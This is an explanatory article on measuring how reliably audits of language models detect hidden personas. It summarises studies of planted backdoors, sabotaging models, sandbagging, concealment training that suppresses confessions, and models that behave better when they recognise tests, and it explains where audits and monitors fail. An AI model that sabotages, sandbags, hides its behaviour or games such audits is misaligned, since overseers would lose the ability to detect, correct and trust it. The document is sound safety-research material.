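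Miller's formula also relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many scores follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals derived this way, including the adjusted ones Miller recommends for related questions, are unreliable below a few hundred data points. The problem is worse for rare personas, because if none of 500 replies shows the persona, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known with certainty. The exact binomial calculation is safer for counts near zero.

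### The size of existing safety evaluations

Kaur applied both kinds of calculation to eight published evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts written to draw out harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful replies to the 520 prompts.

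The two figures are compatible because 0.1% is below 0.57%. If the true rate is 0.1%, an audit needs nearly 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%, and none of the eight suites is that large. Seven of them are large enough to meet the same threshold if the true rate is 1%.

The suites do much worse at comparing models. Kaur simulated a model whose harm rate had fallen from 1% to 0.5% and found that the chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest, and was 23% for AdvBench.

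Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. Its harm rates are assumed and are the same for every suite, so the suites differ in these calculations only in size. The percentages cannot rank the suites by quality, because XSTest contains safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can check the 0.57% and the 59% on a pocket calculator. The "harm rate" here is the rate that the scorer reports. If the scorer caught only 80% of harmful replies, as the invented grader would, a clean result on AdvBench would bound the real rate at 0.72%.

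### Probes that share a template

These limits depend on the probes being independent, but auditors seldom write 500 unrelated prompts. They are more likely to write 20 templates, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with a relative, and fill in each one 25 ways. If the model reacts mainly to the template, the other 24 versions of each one add little information.

Using only 20 templates does no harm if the auditor only wants the average rate over those 500 prompts and the model answers each one separately. The zero-count limit is even slightly conservative when some prompts elicit the persona more often than others. If a persona had a 0.6% chance of appearing on every prompt, the hand-checked audit would miss it 9% of the time. If it appeared every time on three prompts and never on the rest, the average rate would be the same, but the audit would miss it less than 1% of the time.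 An auditor who wants to generalise to other prompts of the same kind, however, has to allow for having sampled only 20 templates.

The usual allowance replaces *n* with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of probes per template, and the intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the denominator, known as the design effect, to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If ρ is 0, every probe counts as a separate observation, and if ρ is 1, all the probes from one template count as a single observation.

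With 25 probes per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the invented audit's 500 probes are equivalent to about 147 independent probes. Using 147 in the zero-count formula would raise the hand-checked detection limit from 0.75% to 2.5%. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own rate. That model gives a limit of 1.5%, twice the original.

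Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests knowledge of industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions written from each underlying rule. Its average ρ was 0.896, so the benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test but raised it by only a tenth on another.

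Clustering can matter less in comparisons between models, because both models are tested on the same clusters and some of the shared difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on a test with 14 subject areas and found a median design effect of 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models was mostly in particular subjects.

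Having the grader judge the same reply repeatedly does not solve the problem either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.5, even a thousand ratings would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

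For a hidden persona, ρ may be close to 1, because the trigger may lie in the template itself. The auditor cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no persona replies to correlate. It is therefore safer to treat the number of templates, rather than the number of replies, as the sample size. If a persona appears in every reply to some templates and in no reply to the others, it could still respond to as many as 14% of templates of that kind after a clean result on 20 of them. When no formula fits the design, an auditor can follow Card and colleagues' recommendation and simulate thousands of audits with assumed rates and correlations, apply the alarm rule to each, and count how often the alarm goes off.

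Published results sometimes leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

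Adaptive conversations are the extreme case of dependence, because a hundred messages may all follow from the same few early turns. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. After five unsuccessful campaigns of 100 messages each, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 45%. Treating the 500 messages as separate trials would give a limit of 0.6% per message.

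One campaign can still provide far more evidence than one fixed probe. If a skilled investigator would expose a given persona nine times out of ten, two independent campaigns would both miss it only 1% of the time. But the auditor has to measure that success rate by trying the same procedure on models that have the persona.

### The prompts behind the average

Every limit calculated here applies to an average over the probes the auditor used, or at most over prompts drawn in the same way. Miller makes the extension to other prompts explicit by assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. People can roughly picture that population for a school mathematics test, but for an audit it is whatever prompts the auditor, or the auditor's prompt-writing model, tends to produce.

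The formulas do not connect that population to the prompts that other people will send. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a model does harm only on one type of prompt, which the test almost never includes and users almost always send. A test of any length can then find no harm, even though the harm rate in use is close to 100%. To rule this out, the auditor needs a reason from outside the test results to think that the model behaves similarly on both sets of prompts.

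## Measuring the detection rate with planted personas

A calculated detection limit assumes that the grader recognises the hidden persona as well as it recognised the labelled examples, that the probes are as independent as the formula supposes, and that no finding gets lost between the transcripts and the verdict. An auditor can test all three assumptions at once by planting a known persona in a copy of the model and checking whether the audit finds it. Biologists call this kind of test a positive control.

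Measurement can contradict a calculation of how large an audit needs to be. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* calculated in advance how many test items an audit would need to show that a model had seen a test during training. In all nine cases that met the paper's conditions, the calculated number was too low, at 54% to 86% of the number actually needed. The paper attributes the error to an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples.

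The test should also cover the whole audit, not just its most sensitive part. *CleanScore* (2026) looks for models that do better on the published wording of a test question than on other wordings, and reports an advantage only if two statistical checks agree. In simulations with 200 questions and a planted advantage of ten percentage points, the first check alone detected the advantage in 96% of audits on one benchmark and 100% on another. The full rule detected it in only 5% and 11%, so testing the first check alone would have greatly overstated the audit's detection rate. False alarms were very rare, at 0.4% or less.

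### The auditing games of 2025

The method grew out of an Anthropic exercise in which researchers planted a secret aim in Claude 3.5 Haiku and kept the details from four teams. The researchers invented 52 errors that an automated scorer might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught the model that scorers make these errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five as a check. The model exploited those five as well, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scorer and not just 47 separate habits.

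After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, by finding the documents about scorer errors in a sample of the training data. The fourth team did not have this sample. In the most successful team, one researcher found the documents after 90 minutes.

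The game can't provide a detection rate for behavioural audits. All the teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how success varies between hidden aims. Nobody examined a clean model, so there is no false-alarm rate. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who have played it know the answer.

Researchers can restart a language model as often as they like, and in July 2025 Anthropic published results for three auditing agents built on this idea. The first agent played the same game, with access to the training data and to tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of its runs the test correctly separated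 models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent's task was closest to a search for an unfamiliar persona. It held hundreds of conversations with each test model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and it uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours. A person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so this detection rate reflects the work of both the agent and the reader.

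The researchers used the original game both to develop the first agent and to test it, which they note could inflate its measured success rate. An auditor can avoid this problem by developing the procedure on one set of planted personas and measuring its detection rate on another.

### Choosing the personas and their strength

An average like 7 out of 10 does not indicate how strongly each model showed its behaviour. To find a detection limit, an auditor needs to plant several kinds of persona, each at several strengths.

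The detection rate can depend more on the kind of persona than on the size of the audit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a method that flags a model if its pattern of answers on a safety test looks unlike those of 171 genuine models. The paper tested the method on runs in which models were sandbagging, or deliberately misrepresenting themselves on the test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine models, the method caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging, which presumably leaves the pattern looking normal. Cutting the test from 196 questions to 100 changed each result by only one run. An auditor who had planted only targeted sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how well the method detects sandbagging in general.

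Researchers can vary the strength of a persona in three ways:

- They can change the share of training examples that show the persona and fill the rest with ordinary replies.
- They can scale the fine-tuning update. Fine-tuning adds a set of changes to the model's internal weights, and adding only half of each change gives a weaker version without any new training.
- They can make the condition broader or narrower, so that the persona appears at any mention of the sea, for example, or only in questions about fishing trips.

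The first two mostly affect *e*, the chance that the persona appears when a probe meets its condition. The third affects *a*, the chance that a probe meets the condition. None of them produces a predictable expression rate, so the researchers have to measure it in each finished model.

Planted personas are most useful at strengths where the audit might either catch or miss them. For the invented audit with unchecked flags, whose calculated limit was 2.7%, sensible expression rates would be about 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. If every planted persona showed in half of the replies, the audit would catch nearly all of them and the auditor would learn almost nothing about its limit.

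### Checking that the persona took hold

If the training failed to produce the persona, the audit had nothing to find and a negative result is correct. This is a risk even with published test models, and it may explain why six of the 13 AuditBench models failed the screen in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of replies to prompts containing its trigger, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points.

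| Met both criteria | Failed at least one |
|---|---|
| Opposes AI regulation | Defers to users who are wrong |
| Withholds help that could harm animals | Flatters users |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | Promotes itself |
| Invents citations on AI safety | Favours Russian interests |
| Encourages emotional attachment | Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit |
| Defends the dignity of objects | Hides messages about AI welfare in data |
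| Hard-codes answers to impossible programming tasks | |

Suppose an audit found the seven behaviours on the left and none of those on the right. A simple count would give a detection rate of 54%, even though the audit found every behaviour that was clearly there.

A behaviour that failed the screen may still have been present, however. The documentation describes one model as *subtly* favouring Russian interests, but the scoring instructions gave zero to any balanced answer with a neutral conclusion, so a slight slant could have gone unnoticed. Flattery may have failed because ordinary models flatter people too, which makes a 20-point gap harder to reach. AuditBench had used other prompts and another scorer in its own checks.

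The 50% criterion suited the researchers' purpose of finding clear examples to test a new technique. It would be too strict for measuring a detection limit, which requires models that rarely show their persona, for example in 3% of replies. The auditor should record each model's expression rate and exclude only models that behave no differently from a clean one.

Measuring a low expression rate takes many replies. If the true rate is 1%, 5,000 replies give an estimate with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. With 500 replies, the standard error is 0.44 points, which would make it hard to tell 1% from 0.5%. The people who planted the persona, unlike the auditor, know the trigger, so they can sample replies to triggered prompts, where the rate is higher, and then estimate how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

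Researchers should measure how often the planted persona appears on prompts beyond the audit's own probes. If none of those probes triggered the persona, its measured rate would be zero, and the audit's failure to find it would look correct. Researchers also should not rely on the audit's own grader. A grader that misses most of the persona's replies would make the persona look rarer than it is, and the audit would seem to perform well for such a rare persona. Having people label a sample of replies avoids this grading problem.

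### Clean controls and blind auditors

The auditor should examine clean models alongside the planted ones, without knowing which are which. Otherwise an audit that reports a hidden persona in every model would appear perfect. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit that came close to this. The audited model had been trained to insert security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. An auditor model read 36 of its outputs and judged whether the audited model was following a hidden conditional policy. The auditor answered yes in all ten repetitions, and in nine out of ten for a clean control. The two models' results differed only in whether the auditor named the right trigger.

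The best control is a model trained in the same way as the planted model but without the persona. In a separate experiment, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used five such pairs. Each planted model misbehaved, for instance by leaving out safety warnings, only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The researchers tried ten prompting tricks to expose this behaviour, such as starting the model's answer with the first words of a confession. The planted models and the controls seemed to reveal hidden behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, the researchers could have mistaken some of those replies for detections.

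Blinding matters most when people make the final decision. An auditor who knows that a model has a planted persona will keep looking until they find it, and will read ambiguous replies with suspicion. Even a blinded auditor is likely to be more suspicious in an exercise where half of the models have a planted persona than in a routine audit where they expect none. Adding clean controls reduces this effect and gives a better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

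The test with planted personas should use the same settings as the real audit, including the number of probes, the grader, the threshold, the reading time and the form of the final report. A detection rate measured with twice the usual reading time, for example, is the rate for a different audit.

### Drawing the detection curve

After the audit, the auditor plots the share of planted models flagged at each expression rate. The detection limit is the expression rate at which that share reaches 95%.

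Published curves of this kind are rare for hidden personas, but Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured one for a bias audit. They had language models rate descriptions of 10,000 fictional people in India on questionnaire items, such as whether the person was the life of the party. They then looked for interactions, meaning pairs of identities that together changed the ratings by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. To test the method, they built data without interactions, then planted some of known size by shifting the ratings of everyone in a few chosen groups. They measured the size of each planted interaction in standard deviations of the variation that the identities did not explain separately.

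| What the researchers planted | Found at 0.2 SD | Found at 0.5 SD | Found at 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random interactions, in nine trait scores | 2% | 52% | 95% |
| Five random interactions, in individual answers | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Interactions copied from real results, in individual answers | 4% | 52% | 100% |

The first row gives a 95% detection limit of about one standard deviation. In the second row, the limit is above the sizes shown. The results in the third row look much better, but the researchers warn that they had copied interactions their own method had already found, which are the kind it detects well. An auditor who plants only personas that earlier audits uncovered would overestimate the detection rate for the same reason.

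The detection rate also depended on the direction of the effect. An older criterion compares each group's distance from the average with the distances of its two identities taken separately. With false alarms controlled, it detected 93% of interactions of 0.8 standard deviations that pushed a group further in the direction in which it already differed from the average, but only 35% of equally large interactions at a right angle to that direction. The new method detected 90% and 97%, respectively.

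Rahul and colleagues had an easier task than someone planting personas, because they added their effects to recorded answers. They therefore knew the exact size of each effect and could generate data with little effort. They estimated false-alarm rates from 500 clean datasets per setting, which is enough to place a rate of 5% between 3.3% and 7.3%. When they rounded the clean data to whole numbers, to match real questionnaire answers, the share of datasets with a false alarm rose from about 5% to 20%, or to 40% if they also counted flags on interactions that the rounding itself had created. When they planted five interactions of one standard deviation, they found 29% of them in the rounded answers and 56% in the unrounded ones.

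A single curve can also hide differences between personas. Suppose someone tests the invented audit on ten planted personas, five of which are more polite than the others. The grader recognises only 30% of the replies that show the polite personas, compared with 80% for the other five. At an expression rate of 2.7%, the calculated limit, the audit would find the polite personas about 40% of the time and the others 95% of the time. The combined curve would reach 95% at an expression rate of about 6.3%, and the curve for the polite personas alone would reach it at 7.3%. If nobody knows which group an unfamiliar persona would resemble, 7.3% is the safer figure to report.

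### Anthropic's saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared three models that sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. They made the first benign model by further training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on internal Anthropic knowledge, then made the other four from that model. The second benign model had additional training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

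To produce the saboteurs' training data, the team instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and gave it real tasks from Anthropic's staff. The model planned each answer in a private scratchpad. The team then removed the instructions and the scratchpad and trained new models on the remaining tasks and answers. For two of the saboteurs, the team had told the model to sabotage subtly, and for the third, to do as much damage as possible. The team also trained one of the two subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

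Before the audit, the team checked that the saboteur models did sabotage tasks by having a grader examine replies to new ones. When the grader counted any flaw that might be sabotage, it found some even in the benign models. When it counted only clear signals, such as destructive actions that could not be mistakes or comments stating the intention, it found some in all three saboteurs and none in the benign models. The sabotage was mostly confined to work for Anthropic. On outside users' coding tasks, the two subtle saboteurs showed clear signals less than 1% of the time.

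The audit used the same settings as a real one. Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models from Petri's reports and transcripts, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each saboteur and under 50% for each benign model. He had some doubts about the benign models because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. One of them, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false report.

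On its own, the automated auditor exposed only the most destructive saboteur. Its summaries of the other two did not mention sabotage, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those for bizarre behaviour.

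Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models also scored much worse than the released version, so an auditor who used it as the only reference would probably have flagged them too.

The team calls the sabotage overt because they had not trained the models to hide it from auditors, and all three models sometimes committed obvious sabotage. The exercise therefore tested a fairly easy case.

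### How much a few planted models can show

Five correct verdicts out of five is good evidence that the audit does better than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32 attempts, and Bowman also found explicit examples of sabotage in all three saboteurs. But five models are much weaker evidence of how often the audit would succeed with others.

If an audit detects a share *D* of all models like the saboteurs, it will detect three out of three with probability *D*³. The 95% lower bound is the value of *D* at which that probability is only 5%:

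$$D^3 = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = 0.05^{1/3} = 37\%.$$

The same reasoning applies to the two benign models. If the audit wrongly flags a share *F* of benign models, it will clear both with probability (1 − *F*)². This probability is 5% when *F* is 78%, so two correctly cleared models can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

| Result | 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Bowman and the automated auditor found 3 of 3 saboteurs | detection rate at least 37% |
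| The automated auditor alone found 1 of 3 | detection rate at least 1.7% |
| The 2025 agent and its human readers found 7 of 10 behaviours | detection rate at least 39% |
| Bowman cleared 2 of 2 benign models | false-alarm rate at most 78% |

Seven detections out of ten give a slightly higher lower bound on the detection rate than three out of three, despite the three misses. The two approaches differed on only two models, which is too few to establish that a human reader improves the audit. The better evidence for that improvement is that the team could trace how the summaries had left out the incriminating transcripts.

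Showing a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 planted models without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The total rises to 46 if the audit misses one model and to 61 if it misses two. Showing a rate of at least 95% takes 59 models without a miss. Likewise, 59 clean controls without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%.

These numbers apply to a single strength. Testing five strengths separately at the 95% level would take 295 planted models. An auditor can use fewer by fitting one S-shaped curve to the results from all the strengths, but the estimated limit then depends partly on the assumed shape. At Bowman's pace of two hours for five models, reading the transcripts for 29 planted models and 29 clean ones would take about 23 hours. A large company could spare that time, but after the first dozen the reader might start to recognise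 what planted models look like.

The sample size in all these calculations is the number of planted models, not the number of transcripts. Bowman used the 2,100 transcripts to reach only five verdicts, one for each model. Repeating an automated audit doesn't increase the sample size either. The auditor in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* flagged the planted model in all ten audits, which would give a lower bound of 74% on the detection rate if each audit had been of a different model. Since they were all of the same model, the 74% is a lower bound only on how often the auditor would flag that model.

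Even separate models may not be fully independent. The three saboteurs shared a base model and learned from only two sets of sabotage instructions, so an audit that catches one of them is more likely to catch the others. The design effect used for probes that share a template gives a rough correction for this. Sixty planted models made from ten personas at six strengths each, with a correlation of 0.3 between models that share a persona, are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The 56 test models that Sheshadri and colleagues released have only 14 different behaviours. Finding all 56 would support a detection rate of at least 94.8% if every model counted separately, but only 80.7% if an audit always caught either all or none of the models with the same behaviour.

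## Whether the measured detection rate carries over to the real model

An audit that has found 29 out of 29 planted personas can probably find others like them. The model under audit may have a persona of a different kind, though. To apply the measured rate to it, the auditor has to assume that the real persona is no harder to find than the planted ones. If *D*(θ) is the detection rate for a persona with expression rate θ, the assumption is

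$$D_{\text{real}}(\theta) \ge D_{\text{planted}}(\theta).$$

Confidence bounds on a detection rate account for chance in the sample of planted personas, but not for whether the rate carries over to the real model. Planting another 30 personas of the same kind therefore narrows the bounds but gives no new information about the real persona.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty, which they call spectrum bias. A study can measure a test's sensitivity correctly for its own patients and still overstate it for people whose disease is harder to detect. Suppose that a cancer test catches 95% of advanced tumours and 40% of early ones. A study of 90 hospital patients with advanced tumours and 10 with early ones would measure a sensitivity of about 90%. In a screening programme where four tumours in five are early, the same test would catch 51%.

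Planted personas also tend to be easier to detect than personas that arose by accident. Researchers train them in with thousands of examples, which can make them stronger and cruder. In many of the models, asking about the persona is enough to reveal it. The narrow training may also leave traces that an auditor can find without seeing the persona itself. Researchers usually discard any model in which they could not confirm the persona, so the faintest personas rarely reach the audit.

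### AuditBench: how much the planting method matters

Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in two ways in AuditBench (February 2026) so that its results would depend less on any one technique. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Half of the copies learned from 6,000 chats, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the assistant had behaved that way.

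Many of these models confessed when questioned. The team considered this unrealistic, so it added one of two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind used transcripts of confessions with the admissions edited out. The stricter kind also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gives the 56 models.

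An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gives the model being examined some text without chat formatting, such as the opening of a letter or memo, and lets the model continue. A second language model writes up to 100 of these openings at a time. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique did no better than chat, partly because in two thirds of those runs the agent never tried it.

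The 58.0% averages success rates that differ widely between groups of models. On models trained on documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stricter kind. The four groups are equal in size, so its success rate on models trained on chats must average about 31%. On the chat-trained models with the stricter concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

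The tool probably does so well on the first two groups because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more such documents when given raw text. The choice of tool also mattered for the models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity did not help. A different tool, which makes the target write the *user's* next message, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users tended to say that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could see what to test.

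In both cases the agent worked backwards from the training material. A persona that emerged as a by-product of ordinary training would have no such concentrated material behind it, so these tools might add very little. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

The detection rate also depended on how the search matched the behaviour. In one configuration the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target, starting from 106 standard instructions, as well as chat with the target itself. Overall it did slightly worse than with chat alone, at 30.9% against 35.5%, but the averages conceal large differences in both directions:

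| Planted behaviour | Found with Petri's summaries and chat | Found with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 41 of 64 runs | 17 of 64 runs |
| Withholds help that could harm animals | 37 of 64 runs | 60 of 64 runs |

Longer conversations seem to have helped with the first behaviour. On the second, the summaries distracted the agents. Those that read them questioned the target about a third as often, and half used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. An auditor who had planted only one of these behaviours would have reached the wrong conclusion about which method to use on the other. Each row covers 16 runs on each of four models, so the differences are less certain than they would be with 64 independent runs.

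These figures count a run as a success if another language model judged that one of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. A real audit is harder, because someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. The agent also worked on the premise that there was something to find, and its instructions urged it to keep looking even after it was confident of an answer. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. An agent with the same instructions would presumably submit guesses about a model with no planted behaviour too.

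The team refined its tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training, and the published averages include behaviours from that set. Some of the tools' advantage on models with that training may therefore come from tuning.

Planting can also leave accidental clues. In the first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data taught many of the models with stricter concealment training to write the user's next reply after their own answer. A scan of 11,060 transcripts flagged this in 20.3%, and all but five of the flagged transcripts came from those models. An auditor could have learned to recognise planted models by this fault alone. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of this fault on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

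Better-made test models can be harder to audit, but not always. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models for clinical use, each with a planted bias. Among models with a gender bias, one of the auditing tools tended to find less in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40), as one would expect if clumsy training makes a bias conspicuous. Among models with a racial bias, however, the same tool tended to find more in those that were more accurate in their own field (correlation +0.49). A single correction for how well the bias was planted would therefore not suit both groups.

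### An effect that the audit cannot see

The carry-over problem also affects *CleanScore*, which compares a model's accuracy on published and reworded test questions. The researchers deliberately put test questions into the training data to find out how much of a real leak this comparison would detect.

The researchers trained each of four small models four times on a mixture that included 100 of the 200 arithmetic questions in the audit. Such training also changes a model's performance on everything else, so they subtracted the change on the 100 questions they had not leaked. On average, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on its published wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen.

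The audit measures only the difference, which is about 6 points. It therefore misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A figure above 100% would mean that the leak helped more with the rewordings than with the originals. This happened with one of the four models, which gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewordings. The audit would have shown a slight disadvantage on the published questions, which would look like evidence that there had been no leak.

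The 76% detection rate may not apply to an accidental leak in a large model, because the models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the leak was deliberate and concentrated. More training runs would not narrow the interval much, because every run used the same 200 questions.

On a multiple-choice science test, the audit missed the leak. Training on the questions and their correct answers raised accuracy by 49 points on the published versions and 51 points on the rewordings, so the audit measured a gap of −2 points. The rewordings kept the original answer options, so a model that had memorised the right option could select it in either version. When the researchers reworded the options as well, about 20 points of the gain remained, averaged over four training runs.

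A persona audit can fail in the same way. An auditor who asks each question once with a suspected trigger and once without it can detect only differences between the two sets of replies. If the persona has spread to the untriggered questions, the difference will understate how often it appears, and if it appears equally often in both sets, the auditor will miss it. A test with planted personas would not reveal this weakness if every one of them appeared only with its trigger.

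How someone plants an effect changes how visible it is, even when the audit stays the same. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* trained a small model on test items in four forms and measured how strongly each form showed up afterwards. The signal was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled and practically zero for answers alone. Under the paper's planning formula, the number of items an audit needs rises with the inverse square of the signal, so the shuffled copies would need roughly five times as many as the exact ones. An auditor who had planted only exact copies would have set the sample size far too low for the others. (The paper warns that the four forms did not involve equal doses, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the form itself.)

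### Models that conceal a trait or recognise a test

Most planted personas do nothing to avoid discovery except refuse to confess. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people design the models to defeat the audit. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers that hid their abilities on tests. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

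In a trial game with simpler models, methods that used only inputs and outputs mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagger. For the final game, the first team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave some of the honest models distracting habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was a sandbagger. When they were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly.

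An estimate of the auditors' detection rate from the trial game would have been badly wrong for the final game. But two sandbaggers are too few for a replacement estimate, and Taylor and colleagues say that even the ten models in both games together are too few. They also point out that a real sandbagger could be easier to find than theirs, for example if it reasoned openly about its strategy, or harder, if it adapted to the auditors' attempts.

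The AuditBench results from 2026 suggest that training a model to conceal a behaviour can make auditing tools less useful as well as reduce confessions. With the milder concealment training, tools that inspect a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 points lower with the same tools than with ordinary chat. A detection rate measured on the first group would therefore have overstated the tools' usefulness on the second.

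A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier evidence that leading models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. The detection rate carries over only if the planted personas react to the test as the real one does, but a persona trained to appear whenever its trigger does will usually do so even when the model recognises the test.

If the model in the invented audit recognises four in five probes as tests and never shows its persona on those, only the remaining fifth can reveal it, and the hand-checked detection limit rises from 0.75% to 3.7%. The auditor cannot see this in the results, because a well-behaved reply looks the same whether or not the model has recognised the test.

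### Allowing for the difference

The auditor cannot measure how far the real persona differs from the planted ones, but can state how large a difference the conclusion can tolerate. *CleanScore* does this for a related problem. Some rewordings are harder than the original questions, so a model can do better on the originals without having seen them. To estimate this ordinary gap, the researchers wrote new questions that no model could have seen and reworded them in the same way. They then had to assume that the ordinary gap on the real test is similar.

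They made the assumption explicit by setting a limit, *r*, on how far the two gaps may differ. If the audit puts the gap on the published test between *L*₁ and *U*₁, and the gap on the new questions is between *L*₂ and *U*₂, the advantage due to exposure lies in the range

$$[\,L_1 - U_2 - r,\;\; U_1 - L_2 + r\,].$$

Suppose the first gap is between −2 and 5 points and the second between −3 and 3. If the two ordinary gaps are identical, *r* is 0 and the advantage lies between −5 and 8 points. If they may differ by up to 2 points, *r* is 2 and the range becomes −7 to 10. The researchers reported their conclusions for five values of *r* from 0 to 10 points, with 2 points as the main one. They had fixed the five values before seeing the results.

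If *r* is too small, the intervals can often miss the true value. In simulations where the two gaps differed by 5 points, intervals calculated with no allowance for a difference contained the true value only 44.5% of the time. Allowing for a difference of 2.5 points raised this to 93.1%. Allowing for the full 5 points raised it to almost 100%, but made the intervals about twice as wide as with no allowance. The data don't determine which *r* to use, so readers need to see how the conclusion changes with it.

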